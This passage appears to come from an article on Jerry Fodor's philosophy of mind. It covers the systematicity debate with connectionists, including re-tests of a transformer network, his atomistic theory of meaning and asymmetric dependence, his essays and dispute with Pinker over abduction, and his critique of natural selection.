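### Smolensky's reply and Aizawa's objection

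Paul Smolensky, a connectionist at the University of Colorado, tried to escape the dilemma by spreading each representation over many units. In *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, he represents each role in a structure, and each thing that fills a role, as a list of numbers. The network multiplies every number for the filler by every number for its role, then adds together the results for all the role-filler pairs.

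Suppose that John is (1, 2) and Mary is (3, 1), and that the role of lover is (1, 1) and the role of loved is (1, −1). Four units are then enough for the thought that John loves Mary:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Mary as loved | 3 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| John loves Mary (the sum) | 4 | −2 | 3 | 1 |

No single unit stands for John, but the network can still identify him as the lover by adding units 1 and 2, adding units 3 and 4, and halving both results, which gives his numbers, (1, 2). Subtracting instead of adding gives (3, 1), which is Mary. The thought that Mary loves John swaps their roles and is represented by 4, 2, 3, −1. Smolensky concluded that a network could have structured representations without merely implementing a classical computer.

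Fodor and McLaughlin denied that this structure has any causal effect. When someone writes down "John loves Mary", the word "John" is on the page and can affect a reader. In Smolensky's network, they argued, only the bottom row of the table exists. The row for John as lover is a step in the theorist's arithmetic, so it cannot cause anything. This argument seems hasty, since engineers explain the movement of a bridge by component forces that nobody can measure separately. Their other objection is harder to answer. Smolensky could design a network to represent both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", but he could just as easily design one that represents only one of them, and nothing in connectionism favours the systematic design. Fodor and McLaughlin wanted an explanation of why minds *must* be systematic. Fodor (1997) argued again in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*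 that Smolensky's solution "still doesn't work".

Classical computers may fail the same test. Aizawa (1997), in *Explaining Systematicity*, agreed that connectionists have no explanation of systematicity, but argued that Fodor and Pylyshyn had set an extremely high standard. Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, describe Aizawa's example of a Turing machine whose symbols include "John", "Mary", "Jane" and "loves". Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but none of the reverse sentences. The machine builds its sentences out of meaningful parts, as Fodor required, but it is not systematic.

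A classicist can add the assumption that the mind's program has no such gaps. Aizawa compared this to an assumption in Ptolemy's astronomy. Mercury and Venus never appear on the opposite side of the sky from the Sun, and Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, had to add a special assumption to explain this. Copernicus did not need one, because in his system both planets circle the Sun inside the Earth's orbit. On Aizawa's view, connectionists and classicists both need an added assumption, as Ptolemy did.

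In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026), Goodale and Mascarenhas give the best available answer for the classicists. A symbol system can have gaps, but only if someone adds rules to keep certain symbols out of certain places. Without those rules, the system is systematic by default. This is an advantage over networks, but it falls short of the necessity that Fodor and McLaughlin demanded of Smolensky.

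### Trained networks

In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in *Nature* that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. They trained it on many tiny artificial languages in which some made-up words stand for coloured discs and others for operations on discs. If "fep" means a red disc and "blicket" means "three times", then "fep blicket" means three red discs. For each new language the network received some examples and a string to translate. The string included a word that had appeared in the examples only on its own, so the network had to combine it with other words for the first time. Lake and Baroni described one version of the network as perfectly systematic.

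Goodale and Mascarenhas tested this version on 100 randomly generated strings from the same kind of language, with every possible pairing of words and colours. The network got 51 strings right under every pairing, 24 under only some, and 25 under none. On one string its accuracy was 62 percent if the new word meant green and 16 percent if it meant yellow, though the colour should have made no difference. In training, the operations had produced results two to eight discs long. The network could learn a word for giving a disc any number of times in that range, but not for giving it once or nine times. Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained a new version without any four-disc results, and it could not reliably handle results of that length.

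Woydt, Wüst and colleagues ran a separate re-test with similar results in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025). The network scored 41 percent on its worst set of problems, partly because it confused a word for "twice" with a word for "three times". They also found that 179 of 200 validation problems used combinations of rules that had already appeared in training.

These results undermine the claim about this network, but they have limits. Neither team tested people on its new problems, although Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better. The network is also small and was trained only on this task, so its mistakes are weak evidence about much larger models. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, also considered larger models and found the gap between networks and people smaller than ever before. Large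 language models can combine things that are unlikely to have appeared together in their training data, for example by writing a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes. They are still sensitive to details such as capital letters and misspellings, but people are not perfectly systematic either.

However, good performance does not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's original question, which was what explains systematic behaviour. They never denied that a network could *behave* systematically, since they thought that a network could implement a classical computer. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, point out that most tests measure only behaviour, and that a system can pass a test by some unintended route. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine minds whose language has just four sentences, one for each way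 that *a* or *b* can stand in some relation to *a* or *b*. A list of the four would produce perfect behaviour, but it would not explain why every such mind has all four rather than only some of them.

Griffiths and colleagues propose that symbols describe the problem a mind has to solve, while something more like a neural network approximately solves it. They concede that the networks they discuss learned from the products of symbolic systems, such as natural language and computer code. A follower of Fodor could reply that the systematicity was already in the data, and that we still need to explain how it got into human language. That reply would lose most of its force if a network were fully systematic without structured representations inside it, and Vegner and colleagues think the challenge would then be over. Researchers have to look inside the networks to find out. They have found components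 that copy their input regardless of its content, which looks a little like symbol processing, but also circuits that break when the input is slightly reworded.

### Against meaning holism

Fodor's work with Lepore was about what gives a representation its meaning, and he thought a great deal depended on the answer. He wrote in 1990 that if his wanting something was not literally a cause of his reaching for it, "it's the end of the world". Psychological laws describe what people with certain beliefs and desires tend to do, so different people must be able to have the same beliefs and desires.

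Popular "conceptual role" theories of meaning seemed to rule this out. They hold that a concept gets its meaning from its links to other concepts, as CAT might from its links to ANIMAL and PET. Fodor had accepted Quine's argument that nobody can separate the links that belong to a word's meaning from mere beliefs about the thing. If some links fix the meaning and there is no way to pick out which, then apparently all of them do, a view called meaning holism. Two people who disagree about anything to do with cats would then have different concepts of a cat, and since everyone disagrees about something, no psychological law would cover any two people.

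Fodor and Lepore argued against meaning holism in *Holism* (1992). The Rutgers obituary says that their books "argued 'meaning holism'", which makes it sound as if they defended it. They accepted that conceptual role theories lead to holism, and took this as a reason to reject the theories. Many holists reply that psychology only requires people to have similar concepts, not identical ones. Fodor and Lepore answered that people have similar concepts of a cat if they share many beliefs about cats, and that sharing a belief already requires having some of the same concepts.

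Fodor concluded that meaning is atomistic, so that what one concept means does not depend on what any other means. He had already illustrated this in 1987 with the philosopher George Berkeley, who believed that chairs are mental. Readers understand this belief, strange as it is. If being a physical object were part of the concept CHAIR, Berkeley would have lacked either that concept or the concept of the mental, and Fodor asked which one he lacked.

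### Horses, and cows on dark nights

A concept that does not get its meaning from other concepts has to get it from the world. Fodor adapted the philosopher Fred Dretske's 1981 theory that a mental symbol means whatever reliably causes it. The Mentalese word HORSE means horses because horses cause people to think HORSE. Fodor pointed out with some amusement that the idea goes back to Skinner, who had applied it to speech.

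The theory has trouble explaining error. On a dark night, a cow can also make someone think HORSE. If HORSE means whatever causes it, it should mean "horse, or cow on a dark night", and the person who sees the cow has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Fodor first proposed that HORSE means whatever would cause it in ideal conditions. But it is hard to say which conditions are ideal without describing them as the ones in which people think of things correctly, which assumes the notion the theory is supposed to explain.

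Fodor's eventual answer was "asymmetric dependence", the proposal that a symbol means the cause on which its other causes depend in a one-sided way. Cows on dark nights cause the symbol HORSE only because horses do. If horses stopped causing it, cows would stop too, since nobody would mistake a cow for a horse. But better street lighting could stop cows from causing HORSE without affecting whether horses do. Fodor did not think that this dependence alone was enough to make something a symbol. According to Rey, many critics missed that the condition was meant only to settle *which* of its possible causes a symbol stands for.

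A standard objection is that the theory reverses the order of explanation. Cows cause HORSE only because horses do, but the natural explanation is that HORSE already means horse and the person has mistaken the cow for one. In that case meaning explains the dependence, so the dependence cannot also explain meaning. Fodor replied that it does not matter why the dependence holds, as long as he can describe it without mentioning meaning. This protects the theory from circularity, but it leaves open whether he had found what meaning consists in or only a reliable sign of it. Rey, who admired the theory's ingenuity, says that it did not meet with "universal acclaim".

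Fodor developed these ideas in books over almost thirty years. *Psychosemantics* (1987) defended everyday talk of beliefs and desires and presented the causal theory. In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), he tried to show that psychological laws could do without any "narrow" meaning inside the head. In *Concepts: Where Cognitive Science Went Wrong* (1998), he argued that the mistake was to explain concepts by their use. *LOT 2* (2008) returned to the language of thought and combined it with his later view of meaning. In his last book, *Minds Without Meanings*, he and Pylyshyn argued that concepts refer to things and have no other kind of meaning.

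A theory on which meaning is only reference has trouble with cases like that of Oedipus, whose thoughts of Jocasta and of his mother refer to the same woman. Fodor's main strategy was to say Oedipus had two Mentalese expressions for her. They have the same content but differ in form, so they can affect his behavior differently. Rey thinks Fodor struggled with such cases from the mid-1990s to the end, and found his various solutions too complicated to sort out.

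### Honours

Two of these books began as lectures. In 1993 Fodor became the first winner of the Jean Nicod Prize, awarded each year to a philosopher of mind or a philosophically minded cognitive scientist, and the lectures he gave in Paris became *The Elm and the Expert*. Carey, Dennett and Pylyshyn all won the prize later. *Concepts* came from his John Locke Lectures at Oxford, which Rey dates to 1997. Fodor also held a Guggenheim fellowship and was a member of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Rey lists him as a vice-president and president of the American Philosophical Association. The association has a separate president for each of its three regional divisions, and Fodor was president of the Eastern Division.

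## Public essays, the limits of computation and the attack on Darwin, 1991–2010

From 1991 Fodor also wrote for general readers. The *London Review of Books*, a literary fortnightly, published his first piece on 27 June of that year. When he died, the paper's editors counted thirty pieces, the last from January 2013. His two most disputed later books are closely tied to these essays. A 1998 review led to his book on the limits of computation, and in 2007 he used the paper to present his attack on Darwin to a wide audience for the first time.

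### Essays for the London Review

Most of the pieces were reviews of books about the mind. Fodor began with Colin McGinn's papers on the mind-body problem and went on to review John McDowell, Donald Davidson and Dennett. He also reviewed two novels about apes, both of which he found "amply unsuccessful", and wrote about Puccini, Wagner and a pop version of *Aida*. He occasionally mentioned his cat, as in a piece on animal consciousness where he argued that whether he may step on the cat's tail depends on whether it hurts the cat, not on what the cat thinks about it.

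Fodor liked to start from something familiar and turn it into a technical point. *Peacocking* (1996), his review of a book on evolution by Richard Dawkins, opens with the old joke about how to get to Carnegie Hall ("Practice, practice"). Fodor then offers another way to get there, in which you take a step at random and, if someone says "warmer", take another from where you are. If they say "colder", you go back and try again. Computer scientists call this hill climbing, and Dawkins thought evolution worked in much the same way. Fodor notes that the method can strand you at a "local maximum", a place where every possible step is "colder" although the hall is somewhere else.

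The *Aida* piece shows his method at greater length. In *Diary*, Fodor (2000) says that he had not been to a musical in about forty years but knew a priori that he disliked them. He also calls himself "pathologically easily embarrassed", which Rey thinks was quite self-revealing. Before he judges the musical, he explains how Verdi's opera works. In most operas the tenor and the baritone both love the soprano, who loves the tenor, so the baritone has little to do except be rejected. Verdi made the baritone Aida's father, so she is torn between two kinds of love, which is more interesting than choosing between two suitors. The musical hardly uses the father, and it turns Amneris, arguably Verdi's best character, into a comic part with a song about clothes. Fodor concluded that its makers had taken the opera apart without knowing what the parts were for. He often treated theories the same way,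 working out what a theory had to do and then looking for what was missing.

In *A Science of Tuesdays* (2000), Fodor reviewed *The Threefold Cord* by Putnam, his former teacher. Putnam had abandoned functionalism and now argued that people perceive things directly, without inner representations. Fodor complained that the book's lesser topics went by faster than his eye could follow. He picked out two main topics, representational theories of perception and theories that identify mental states with bodily ones. Fodor had built *The Language of Thought* on a representational theory, so Putnam was now attacking the foundations of his work. Fodor returned to Putnam in his last piece for the paper, writing that keeping up with him would take at least two ordinary philosophers.

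### The dispute with Pinker

*The Trouble with Psychological Darwinism* (1998) reviewed *How the Mind Works* by the psychologist Steven Pinker and *Evolution in Mind* by Henry Plotkin. Pinker and Plotkin both held that the mind is a computational system, that much of it is innate, and that natural selection built it out of many specialised parts. Fodor thought the two books were probably the best statement of this view in print. He shared their belief in computation and innateness, and he described theirs as a minority position, since most cognitive scientists still thought of the newborn mind as a blank slate. He objected to their claim that the mind is almost entirely modular and to their appeal to natural selection.

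Fodor made fun of Pinker's explanation of why people read fiction. Pinker had suggested that stories give us a catalogue of predicaments we might face, such as Hamlet's suspicion that his uncle killed his father. Fodor wondered what he should do if he had paid the giants who built his castle with the ring he needed to stay immortal, which is roughly the plot of Wagner's *Ring*. He agreed that "you can never have too much insurance". The serious point behind the joke is that a clever person can think of some such benefit for almost anything people do.

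Fodor expanded the review into *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), whose title is a reply to Pinker's. Collins, who reviewed the book, wrote that its last chapter is largely the 1998 piece and that its core is dense and technical. The core is about abduction, or inference to the best explanation, which Times Higher Education's *A defining light in the darkness of the mind* described as common sense.

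### Why abduction is hard to compute

In central thinking, unlike in a module, any belief may turn out to be relevant to any other. Suppose Anna comes home and finds water on the kitchen floor. The obvious explanation is that the dishwasher has leaked. But she also knows that there is a new stain on the ceiling, that the lift has stopped working, and that the family upstairs went away just before a hard frost. A burst pipe upstairs would explain all of this, so she goes upstairs instead of checking the dishwasher. Nobody had told her that the lift or the family's absence was relevant to the water on her floor.

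If Anna had known nothing about the stain, the lift or the frost, a burst pipe would have been a needlessly complicated explanation of some water near a dishwasher. Yet the Mentalese sentence meaning "A pipe has burst upstairs" would have had the same words in the same order. Its simplicity as an explanation therefore depends on the whole set of beliefs Anna would have if she accepted it, not on its form. Clarke's *The Mind Almost Works That Way* lists relevance, strength and centrality as further properties of this kind.

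Classical computation responds only to form, so the mechanism that derives the conclusion that Moby Dick is a mammal needs only its two premises and nothing else in the belief box. Fodor had always thought this was computation's great strength. He now argued that it also kept computation from explaining abduction, in which any other belief may matter.

Fodor considered several solutions. A computer could treat everything Anna believes as one enormous symbol, so that the simplicity of her beliefs as a whole became part of that symbol's form. But then she would have to go through all her beliefs every time she wondered about something. She could save time by considering only the relevant ones, but she would have to know that the lift was relevant before she had thought about it. Researchers in artificial intelligence call a version of this difficulty the frame problem.

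Pinker's allies, such as the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, had a more radical solution. They argued that the whole mind consists of modules, so no part of it ever has to search through everything. They proposed, for example, a module for detecting cheats. Fodor replied that something must first decide which situations are exchanges where someone could cheat, and almost any fact might bear on that too. In his view, the module only moved the problem of abduction to an earlier stage. He concluded that nobody had any idea how most thinking works.

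In *So How Does the Mind Work?* (2005), Pinker joked that his reply would be better titled "No One Ever Said it Did". He denied that a computational mind must resemble a Turing machine, which reads a tape one symbol at a time. Turing invented the machine for a mathematical proof, he said, and nobody had proposed it as a model of the mind. Pinker counted any system as computational if its physical changes mirror logical or statistical relations, including systems that do many things at once or use continuous quantities. He also said he had never meant his mental "organs" to be sealed off from one another like Fodor's modules. He compared them to the organs of the body, which share tissues and interact.

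This does not refute the argument, because a machine that does many things at once still has to find the few relevant beliefs among millions, and calling it computational does not explain how. Pinker's other, more damaging reply was that Fodor had credited ordinary people with the achievements of the whole scientific community over many centuries. The real Anna might well have pulled out the dishwasher first and thought of the lift an hour later. If people get by with rules of thumb that often miss the best explanation, a computer could do the same. Peter Carruthers, in *On Fodor's Problem*, also saw no reason in principle why the problem could not be solved, though he offered only directions for research. Fodor's followers can still say that people think of the lift surprisingly often, and that nobody has written down the rule they use.

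In 2018 Rey took the limits of artificial intelligence as support for Fodor, but by 2026 that support looks much weaker. Medical diagnosis is a clear case of inference to the best explanation. In June 2025, researchers at Microsoft reported that a system built on large language models had correctly diagnosed up to 85 percent of 304 difficult cases from a medical journal, choosing its own questions and tests. Experienced doctors averaged 20 percent on a sample of the cases, although they had to work without colleagues or reference books. Language models are neural networks, so this success does not by itself refute Fodor's claim about classical computation. The models run on ordinary digital computers, but his claim was about how thinking is organised, not about what such a computer can imitate. The success does count against his low opinion of networks. As Pinker reports, Fodor described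 them in his 2000 book as systems that respond only to collections of features and have no syntax, and he did not expect them to solve the problem. The success would also count against the classical claim if researchers found that the networks succeed by implementing a classical symbol system.

### Winged pigs and tame foxes

In *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings* (2007), Fodor turned from evolutionary psychology to the theory of evolution itself. He separated two claims that people usually make together: that all species descend from common ancestors, and that natural selection explains why creatures have the traits they have. He accepted common descent and called the evidence for it overwhelming, but he thought the claim about natural selection might well be false.

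Part of his case was empirical. Fodor argued that some traits are explained by the animal's internal structure rather than its environment. Pigs lack wings because there is nowhere on a pig to put them, not because winged pigs once existed and died out. A pig that could fly would also need a different weight, shape and metabolism. Fodor also described an experiment in which breeders selected silver foxes for tameness over about forty years and some thirty generations. The tame foxes tended to have floppy ears, curly tails and patches of white. The breeders had not selected for these traits, which were "free riders" on tameness.

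Biologists already knew about such cases and doubted that they threatened the theory of natural selection, since a free-riding trait spreads only because it is linked to a trait that is selected. Peter Corning, in the commentary *Fodor's Folly* (2007), found the foxes an odd example because breeding by humans removes the normal pressures of survival in the wild.

### The heart that pumps and thumps

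The more important part of Fodor's case was conceptual. The heart, a stock example in the philosophy of biology, illustrates it. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Among our ancestors, the animals whose hearts pumped were the same ones whose hearts thumped, so both traits were equally correlated with survival. Yet biologists would say that there was selection *for* pumping and that thumping was a by-product. Fodor asked what in the theory of natural selection allows them to draw this distinction.

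Fodor asked whether polar bears were selected for being white or for matching the snow. An animal breeder can answer this kind of question because the breeder had one trait in mind and not the other. A mind can distinguish between things that always go together, just as Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta but did not want to marry his mother. Fodor argued that natural selection cannot make such distinctions because it has no mind. He thought that the comparison with breeding had misled Darwin, and that talk of what "Mother Nature" wants only hid the difficulty.

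The first replies appeared in the London Review's letters of 1 November 2007. The philosopher Simon Blackburn pointed out that one of two linked traits can cause an advantage while the other does nothing. Animals with eyes weigh slightly more because of the proteins in their eyeballs, but they benefit from seeing, not from the extra weight. Tim Lewens, a philosopher of biology, quoted a distinction that Sober had drawn in 1984. There is selection *of* every trait that spreads, but selection *for* a trait only if it causes success in survival and reproduction. This seems to settle the case of the heart, since an animal could live with a silent heart that pumped but not with a noisy one that didn't.

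Fodor answered on 29 November that his critics had misunderstood him. He agreed that scientists can find out which trait caused the bears' success, for instance by dyeing a bear green and seeing how it fares. But he argued that selection acts on the bears that exist, and what would have happened to green ones has no effect on it.

The biologist Jerry Coyne and the philosopher Philip Kitcher were harsher. In a letter quoted by Leiter Reports (2007), they wrote that Fodor "seems to know nothing" about how biologists had used the idea of natural selection for 148 years. They thought "selecting for" was largely a philosopher's invention. In January they wrote a joint letter with Blackburn, Lewens and the biologist Steven Rose that did not use the phrase. They argued that white bears were better at sneaking up on seals, so they ate more and left more offspring, which inherited their colour. This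 explanation requires only that a trait varies, that the variation affects reproduction, and that the trait is inherited.

Fodor conceded that this story was coherent, but said that it "left out the Darwin bit". A Darwinian has to add that the bears flourished *because of* their camouflage, and he denied that this follows from the theory. The complaint is hard to understand, since in the story, camouflage already helps the bears to catch seals. His critics also asked how he would explain the similar bodies of ichthyosaurs, sharks and dolphins, given their different ancestry. Fodor replied that he did not claim to have an alternative explanation of adaptation, only that there had better be one sooner or later.

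### *What Darwin Got Wrong*

Fodor wrote the book that followed in 2010 with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, a cognitive scientist who had edited the proceedings of the 1975 debate with Piaget. About half of the book surveys recent findings on how the internal organisation of creatures affects their evolution. The rest develops the argument about "selection for". Ned Block and Kitcher objected that Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini were denying that there is any fact about which of two linked traits causes success. In their update for the paperback edition, the two replied that this view was preposterous and that they had never held it. They meant that natural selection responds only to correlations between traits and fitness, and that two traits which always occur together have the same correlation with fitness.

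Godfrey-Smith, in *It Got Eaten* (2010), gave the clearest answer. He imagined animals in which one process determines the colour of both the skin and an internal part that nothing sees. A predator spots a badly camouflaged animal and eats it. It makes sense to say that the skin colour led to this death and the internal colour did not. The same can be true of a thousand deaths, which make the better-camouflaged animals more common. No further event called selection has to tell the two colours apart. Godfrey-Smith thought that Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini, who rightly criticised others for talking about selection as if it were an agent, had made a similar mistake themselves.

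They replied that this makes the theory empty. Being a bachelor cannot explain why John is an unmarried man, because the two are the same thing. Similarly, if "selected for" just means "caused reproductive success", a trait's having been selected for cannot explain its success. But biologists use selection to explain why a trait is common now, not why it succeeded. That explanation is neither circular nor true by definition, because it cites what the trait did for earlier animals that passed it on. For example, hearts that pump are common today because they kept our ancestors alive.

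Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also argued that there are no laws of evolution. A law of gravity needs to mention only masses and distances, whatever the objects are. A law about which traits make creatures fit would have to cover every kind of creature in every kind of environment, and they noted that more than ten thousand species are said to share Central Park alone. They did not deny that whiteness had helped polar bears to hide, but they thought each such case was a piece of natural history, with no general theory to unite them. The argument was surprising from Fodor, who had made his name by defending Gresham's law even though monetary exchanges have nothing physical in common. Sober had pointed out that complexity alone does not rule out laws, and Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini admitted that they had no proof, only "straws in the wind".

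*What Darwin Got Wrong* "was received very badly", as Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini wrote, and some reviewers suspected them of being secretly religious. Block and Kitcher (2010), in *Misunderstanding Darwin*, found "no detailed engagement with the practice of evolutionary biology". Prospect's review predicted that the book would dent Fodor's reputation. Richard Lewontin, who with Stephen Jay Gould had made biologists wary of seeing adaptations everywhere, was more sympathetic in The New York Review of Books. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini could also quote biologists who thought that selection was only one of several forces in evolution. But those biologists were arguing about how much selection explains, whereas Fodor's conceptual argument, if it worked, would show that selection explains nothing.

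Fodor had hoped to discredit Darwin's theory as Chomsky had discredited Skinner's. Both Darwin and Skinner explained order in living things by trial and error, with the environment selecting the successes, and the book treats their theories as essentially the same. Godfrey-Smith agreed that the theories were alike but rejected the conclusion about Darwin. He argued that trial and error is a poor account of how people learn because they can reason through a problem or watch someone else solve it. Genes can't do either, so the objection to Skinner doesn't apply to Darwin.
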